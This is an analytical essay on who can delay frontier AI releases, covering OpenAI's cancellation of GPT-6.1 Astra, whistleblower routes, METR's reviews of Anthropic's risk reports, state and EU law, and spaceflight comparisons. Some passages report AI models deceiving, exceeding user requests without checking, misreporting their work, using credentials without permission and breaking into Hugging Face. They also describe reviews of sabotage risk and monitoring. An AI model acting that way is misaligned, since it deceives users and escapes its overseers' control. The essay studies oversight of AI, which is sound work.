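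Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported what it had done. The testers therefore had a measured regression to show management, whereas their colleagues who tested GPT-4o had only been able to describe that model as slightly off.

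None of this falls under the three dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, so a launch team could have argued that the framework didn't require a delay. The cancellation does fit OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Jain was the public face of the decision, but OpenAI hasn't said whether she made it, recommended it or only announced Altman's decision.

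The cost of waiting, C in the earlier formula for the launch decision, was also unusually small. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and the related Sol and Luna models only the week before the cancellation. Customers already had a new model, and most of them had never heard of GPT-6.1. OpenAI then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If that model was already well advanced in September, the company gave up only a few weeks of sales.

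Reputation was another reason to hold back. On September 17 OpenAI had introduced a formal process for reporting its models' misbehaviour, and the first headlines were unflattering, such as International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). Releasing a model that did worse on the same kind of behaviour two or three weeks later would have been hard to explain. It might also have sold badly, since businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The case is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI when the commercial arguments also support stopping it or are weak. It isn't evidence of what OpenAI would have done if a rival had just overtaken it.

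### Comparable delays at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic held back its first model, an early version of Claude trained in the spring of 2022. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. When the founders made that decision, they had not announced a release date and no rival chatbot of that kind was on the market. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT became available. Anthropic has been the main source for this account, which benefits its reputation.

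Anthropic's more recent restrictions also came from management. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, after limiting an earlier version to selected partners. Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release, so Anthropic's launch staff at least supported the decision in public. In November Anthropic announced a longer delay to a model that was still in training, and customers had not been given a release date for it.

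Google kept a chatbot built by two of its engineers from the public for years. The engineers pressed the company to release it, but executives refused, at least once saying that it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to the Wall Street Journal's *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023). Google also had a commercial reason for caution, because a chatbot that answered questions directly could have taken traffic from its search advertising.

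After ChatGPT's success, Google prepared to launch its own chatbot, Bard. In March 2023, two employees who reviewed AI products for risks tried to stop the release because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times' *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023) reports, citing unnamed people, that the director of their group changed their assessment to remove their recommendation against the launch and play down the risks. The director replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment like Bard should go ahead.

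Google opened Bard to the public later that month as a limited experiment, which it said was a response to these internal debates. Even by the director's account, the reviewers could list the dangers but had no say in the launch. Their objections may have led Google to limit who could use Bard at first.

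## How employees raise objections before and after a release

An evaluator who loses an argument about a launch can appeal to someone more senior, report a breach of the company's safety rules, contact a regulator, resign or speak publicly. Outside evaluators often have about a week with a new model. An internal appeal can succeed in that time but the other routes rarely do, although some have led to later changes in companies' contracts and rules.

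### Appeals and reports inside the company

An appeal takes only hours if the evaluator can reach someone willing to act. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly got GPT-4 Turbo reviewed this way. But a junior evaluator normally goes through a manager, who may soften the objection before passing it on, as a Google director allegedly did with a warning about Bard.

A formal report is harder to soften, but it takes longer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person who made the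 report from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

If an evaluator files a report eight days before a launch, there is about a 9% chance that a quarterly board update falls in that period. Otherwise, Anthropic has to tell the board before the launch only if its investigators have confirmed the breach and found a material risk. The policy doesn't require the company to delay the launch while they investigate.

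The channel also covers only breaches of this one policy. When Anthropic published its reporting rules, AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, noted that other misconduct came under policies that were not yet public. The group also thought outside evaluation organisations could use the channel. In 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might break the policy. An evaluator with a week left before a release may find asking informally more useful than filing a report, because they can get an answer without accusing anyone.

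OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. It commits OpenAI to investigating the report but sets no deadline for doing so. The framework also sets no minimum time for a safety review, so an evaluator would struggle to describe a hurried review as a breach.

Few policies or laws set time limits for these routes, so most of the times below are estimates.

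| Route | Time needed | Could it stop a launch a few days away? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a senior colleague | Hours to days | Yes, if that person can delay the launch and agrees |
| Report a breach internally | Days to months | Only if the breach is clear and executives choose to wait |
| Contact a regulator | Weeks to months | Unlikely |
| Resign | A day | Only if the company fears losing more staff |
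| Speak publicly | A day | Possibly, at a high personal risk |

### Two resignations in 2024

An evaluator who resigns loses access to the model and puts little pressure on a company that can replace them. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024, the week the company launched GPT-4o. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't claim that any particular model had failed a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

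Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its models approached human ability. His best evidence was his exit contract, which included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign. Vested equity is stock an employee has already earned, and most people would expect to keep it when they leave.

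In May 2024, Vox published the terms of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with departing employees. OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign, and those who did sign could not reveal that the agreement existed. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days, the coverage led OpenAI to drop the threat and release most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, but GPT-4o was already on sale by then.

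In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said it was removing the clauses. Anthropic now promises not to impose such clauses in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and to let anyone bound by one disclose that it exists.

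These changes leave confidentiality agreements in place, so a former evaluator may be free to call a launch reckless but still be barred from publishing the test results that support that claim.

### Open letters and a court brief

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which complained mainly about confidentiality. Sayidali and colleagues quote the signers' objection that broad agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Whistleblower laws protected reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal. They wanted an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation, and asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after every other route had failed. The four signers who still worked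 at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. They argued that the nonprofit had to keep control of the company, because without that control the business would have a reason to cut corners on safety. They also described, from experience, how OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit's control to recruit staff. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain, and in May it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talks with two state attorneys general. The brief was one of many objections to the plan, so its effect is hard to isolate. But the nonprofit's committee can now halt a release, so the campaign to preserve the nonprofit's control is more relevant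 to later launches than most protests about a single model.

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which some executives also signed. A copy of the signer list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

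The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the text, which argues that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter offers little help to an evaluator who wants to delay next week's launch, and an executive could even cite it as a reason to go ahead. About a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous, even though the letter was mild and their bosses had signed it. Some may only have wanted to avoid publicity.

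According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI responded that the world might one day need to pace AI development, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that society might need time to "harden" against new abilities. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra ten days after the letter, but the breach was a stronger reason to slow it than the letter was.

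Employees have also tried to influence a decision before their companies made it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged the two companies in 2026 not to loosen limits on military uses of AI. Both companies were reportedly still negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. Contract talks can last for weeks, which gives staff more time to organise than they get between a test result and a launch.

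### Departures and dismissals in 2026

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, point out that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, though nobody outside the company can rule it out. Whatever the real reason, other employees who see a critic leave may decide to keep quiet.

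Safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni publicly appealed to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed them, when they could no longer run tests or attend meetings.

Most of these accounts come from OpenAI, but Anthropic has lost safety staff as well. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and published his farewell letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern what people do, but he didn't describe a launch or decision he opposed. His letter is evidence of pressure inside the company, but it is too general to show that anyone overruled an evaluator.

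Departures can still influence a company that expects more of them. Andrew Freedman said more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause on Astra. If he was right, management was responding to the risk of losing many people at once, and a single evaluator can't create that risk in a week.

### Shares and pay

Evaluators usually hold the same kind of stock as the launch team. It normally vests in instalments over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the unvested part. Suppose an evaluator's grant is worth $2 million and vests evenly over four years. After two years, a delay that lowers the share price by 1% would reduce the value of the whole grant by $20,000, while dismissal would cost the evaluator $1 million in unvested stock. Evaluators may therefore be afraid to demand a delay even when they would accept its effect on their stock.

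Private companies have additional influence over employees because they control when employees can sell their stock. OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. In 2024, after complaints that it could exclude former employees from such sales, it had promised them equal treatment. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its employees depend less on the company's permission to sell, though staff usually have to wait some months after a listing. They also see the share price react to news about their work. The price rose after the November delay, which suggests that slowing down doesn't always cost shareholders money.

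No leading AI company is known to pay its evaluators independently of its share price. The nearest precedent is at Microsoft, which in 2024 tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on cybersecurity after hackers broke into its systems. A scheme like that wouldn't protect an evaluator who delays a launch.

### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report violations of it. For example, Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says that any employee may report their company for false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks.

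A smaller group, called "covered employees", may also report a danger when the company has broken no rule. This group is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most evaluators of dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer on the launch team who learns that the company skipped a test might not. The Institute for Law & AI considers the boundary ambiguous. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group.

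Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. METR (2026) summarises the threshold as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through listed causes such as biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. A model that encourages a few users to harm themselves would fall well below this threshold. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form.

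Employees can take these concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists are not on the list. Including superiors helps evaluators because a warning to a manager about a catastrophic danger is legally protected even before anyone contacts the government.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The law requires monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly updates to officers and directors. If testing lasts only a week, the model will probably be on sale before the first update arrives.

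Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and if they win, the company pays their lawyers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that unclear remedies and the lack of compensatory and punitive damages will make these cases long and expensive. The attorney general's first annual summary of reports from covered employees is due by January 1, 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how often people have used the law.

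### The European tool and the federal bills

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a company that provides AI models can use it to anonymously report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, and officials can reply through a secure inbox. The Commission said that, from August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive would protect people who report such breaches. Anonymity helps an evaluator less when only five people have seen a test result, because the company can guess who reported it. An employee in San Francisco may also find it hard to enforce a European protection against an American employer.

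The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It was referred to a committee that month, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, members of Congress or a superior at their company about a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a report based on a reasonable belief would be protected even if the belief turned out to be wrong.

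Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay and compensation for other losses. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights or to force disputes into arbitration first. These protections would make objecting less risky, but 180 days is longer than the typical gap between major releases.

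Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. If one passed, an employee could take a warning to an official with the power to stop the launch.

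### Objecting to a launch that is legal but rushed

Suppose an evaluation team asks for 20 days and gets five. It finds no dangerous ability, but its leader tells the chief executive that the tests were too short to rule one out. The company launches anyway and later dismisses the leader for being difficult. In California, the dismissal may be legal, because employers there can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

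SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the leader, because the leader reported that there was too little testing, not that there was a specific, catastrophic danger. The leader would have a better chance under the federal bill but could still lose. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe, so the leader might win by pointing to a worrying result from an earlier checkpoint. Without such a result, the leader would have to argue that not knowing what a model can do is itself a specific danger. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect a leader who went to a newspaper.

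An employee has a stronger case when the company has broken a written promise, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it. That framework may not be the company's best-known safety policy. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53, and Anthropic addresses the law's definitions in separate compliance documents. Breaking a voluntary policy might therefore not break the law. But if a company promised 20 days of testing in the framework the law covers, any employee could report a five-day test as a violation.

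## What outside evaluators and the law can stop

Outside evaluators can criticise a launch without risking a job or shares at the company, but the developer decides what they see, and no leading AI company is known to need their consent before a release. Governments have more power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models already on the market, although American law doesn't require a company to get permission before launching one.

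### What an evaluator receives

An outside evaluator usually gets an early checkpoint for a few days or weeks, as METR did with o3, and tests it through an external interface. These tests don't reveal how the company trained the model or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitors.

METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start running without permission. The assessment covered a fixed month, from February 16 to March 16, and wasn't tied to a launch. This meant METR didn't have to rush to meet a release date, but also that no release depended on its findings.

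Documents can matter as much to outside evaluators as access to the model. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Commercial testing firms charge the developer, while taxpayers fund the UK's AISI. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. It could still lose access if it annoyed Anthropic, and it can't do much of its work without that access.

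An outside evaluator's findings usually don't bind the company because the evaluator's rights come from an agreement with the company. The company can therefore get outside criticism without giving up control of the launch.

### METR's October 2026 review

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It broke the argument into eight claims. One was that the models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another was that the models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic also argued that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

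On October 20, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

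This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the safety argument gets weaker with each better model, and Anthropic had released a new one in September. The withheld examples also show that reviewers need the private version, because someone who read only the public report would have overrated the monitoring.

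Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes to the wording and method after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions. A company that wanted only praise would probably have used its veto. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a criticism before the company sees it.

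### More access, more redactions

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced near-employee access for six METR staff, including company hardware, office space and almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information.

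On November 5, METR published two documents under the new arrangement. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automating AI research.

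The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR knew far more than it had in October, but outsiders were less able to check its conclusions.

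### Thirty days to comment

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sends a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can therefore arrive 37 days after the board gets the report. Under the usual procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then. Anthropic promises to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust review the report, and may later require this.

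A full outside review is required only when the Trust requests one, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the risk. Williams and Freund, writing before the Trust could request a review, called the conditions narrow and concluded that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

The actual reviews in 2026 came later than a 30-day limit might suggest.

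| METR's review | Evidence it used | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private material | March 12, 35 days after the model's launch |
| Automated research, February report | The report and private material | May 8, 92 days after Opus 4.6 launched |
| Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report | October 20, 97 days after July 15 |
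| Automated research, August report | Internal version and extensive private data | November 5, 113 days after July 15 |

No release is known to have waited for any of these outside reviews. The Anthropic sabotage report that METR (2026) reviewed is dated six days after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after the November reviews, so it could have held the models for METR, but no public evidence suggests that it did, and its policy didn't require it to.

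The May review shows what can go wrong when the checking comes after launch. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse in its questions, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It eventually agreed because of evidence that appeared after the launch, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic turned out to be right, but it released the model before anyone had that later evidence.

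Reviews affect what Anthropic publishes. METR expected the company to revise its public reports after both earlier reviews. Those revisions could make the next launch decision better informed.

### How independent METR is

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), treated embedded evaluators as a major safeguard. He proposed that every leading company give them lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

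Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly wrong. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke the only authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it were held to the standards for accountants.

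Under Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for full reviews, reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. The rules don't exclude friends of employees.

The October review is decent evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, and better access doesn't change that. A bank supervisor who finds a serious problem can draw on the government's powers, whereas a METR employee can only write a report.

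Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could verify. Giving METR a veto would therefore move the judgement to someone with less to gain from the launch, but it wouldn't make the judgement much more certain.

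### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to have a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of those assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could still comply by saying so.

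Under the law, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation but can't delay a launch. In the earlier example, a delay cost the company $50 million. A company that expected to pay the maximum for one violation would still save $49 million by launching on time, before counting the damage to its reputation.

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a framework when the company that wrote it also interprets it.

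New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and replaced most of the text with rules close to California's. The amended law creates a dedicated oversight office and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they won't need the office's approval to launch a model.

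California may do more to define who counts as independent. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced OpenAI's support for two bills that the legislature had sent to the governor. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set independence rules for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it backed that day, and said the recent jump in AI abilities had changed its mind.

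### The European Code of Practice

The EU's code comes closest to requiring separation of duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter have to divide responsibility for serious risks into four roles: oversight, management, monitoring and assurance that the controls work. The person responsible for assurance reports to the board's supervisory side or another independent body, much as an internal auditor would, but the code doesn't give that person a veto over a release.

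Signatories also need qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. The code's 20 business days for testing are only guidance, so a company with a good reason could argue for less.

A signatory must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before it sells a model in Europe. It must also give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model by release day, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The signatory doesn't need the office to approve the report, and with the extension, the office may not see the full version until the model has been on sale for three weeks.

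Although the code is voluntary, the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine or withdrawal under these powers is publicly known. A 3% fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, enough to change the launch decision in the earlier example.

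| Rules | Separate reviewer? | Minimum test period? | Can an authority block a release? | Publicly known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | No | None |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No | Not yet in force |
| EU code and AI Act | Usually an outside evaluator, plus internal assurance | No, but 20 business days is the guide | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None |
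| US voluntary access | Government testers, if the company agrees | No, access lasts up to 30 days | Not under the voluntary scheme | Commerce used export controls instead |

### The American government's halt

In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Thirty days is about 21 working days, so the full period would roughly match the European guideline and give government testers much more time than most outside evaluators get.

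The government soon showed that it could also stop a release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. The officials who forced the withdrawal had no stake in the launch, and Anthropic couldn't overrule them. But they acted after the models were on sale, so the withdrawal disrupted customers who already relied on the models and couldn't prevent any harm done before June 12.

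OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No METR review is known to have affected a launch from the start. OpenAI had good reason to agree to the nominally voluntary request, because a competitor had just lost two products for 19 days. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A licensing system would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company's own evaluators therefore can't tell an impatient launch team which results would lead officials to object, and outsiders can't know whether officials are judging a model's safety or pursuing some other aim.

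In September the White House tried a gentler approach, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the agreement has four layers of oversight, includes internal and external audits, and might become binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

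### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

In November Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at the leading companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

Major releases come roughly every 110 days, so a wait of that length would take up 55% to 82% of the usual gap. It would be far longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying voluntarily. METR's quickest review in 2026 appeared 35 days after launch, which would fit well within the wait. The other three took more than 90 days, so evaluators would have to work faster or start earlier.

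Like Anthropic's trial, the wait would restrict research inside the company, not sales. That makes sense if the main fear is that AI research will speed up beyond anyone's control, but it gives evaluators little extra time to test whether the public could misuse the model. The proposed power to block training would be a stronger check because a company couldn't overrule it. It would also apply earlier, before a finished model and a launch date had created so much pressure.

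### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that smaller competitors can't afford the auditors, security staff and idle months that large companies can. Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and he thinks regulation can improve companies' incentives.

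In response to the worry that safety rules would favor incumbents, OpenAI says the rules should cover only the few well-resourced companies that build the most capable models, and leave out startups. Lehane also argues that the leading companies already set most of the rules for themselves, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. Anthropic similarly wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Both companies would benefit if the critics were right, but an exemption would protect most small firms. It would be less help to a challenger that had almost caught up, because the full costs would begin just as it became a serious competitor.

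The effect of the waiting period depends on which model a new one must be "much stronger" than. Suppose one company is 90 days ahead of another and the wait is 75 days. If each new model is compared with its own maker's previous model, both companies wait and the leader stays 90 days ahead. If each is compared with the best model from any company, only the leader waits, and its lead in using the new model for research shrinks to 15 days.

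Critics also have reason to check the details of AI companies' legislative proposals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law. He thought it wasn't clearly better than passing no bill.

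## Launch decisions in spaceflight and aircraft certification

For decades, NASA and the makers of passenger jets have had to decide whether a dangerous machine is ready to fly on a set date. After the worst failures, investigators questioned the people involved and published their answers, so these decisions are much better documented than any AI launch. Required signatures did little good when the signer depended on people who wanted to go ahead. Reviewers with their own budget have done better, but not every time.

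| Decision | Who held the power | Who paid the reviewers | Did the review hold against a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger launch, 1986 | NASA managers, who wanted the booster contractor's approval | NASA, as the contractor's customer | No |
| Columbia's last flight, 2003 | The shuttle programme, which also set the schedule | Largely the shuttle programme | No |
| Starliner launch, June 2024 | NASA leaders, with technical reviewers from outside the programme | NASA, outside the programme's budget | No |
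| Starliner's return, August 2024 | The same | The same | Yes, but waiting was cheap |
| 737 MAX certification, 2017 | The US regulator, partly through Boeing employees | Boeing paid its own employees | No |
| 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10, 2022 | The regulator, with tighter limits on delegation | The same | Yes, and Congress moved the date |

### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had tried to stop the launch because they feared that cold would stiffen the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the argument from testimony.

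High winds forced NASA to postpone a launch from January 27 to 9:38 the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). At 8:45 on the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The coldest O-rings on any previous shuttle flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past some of the seals on that flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

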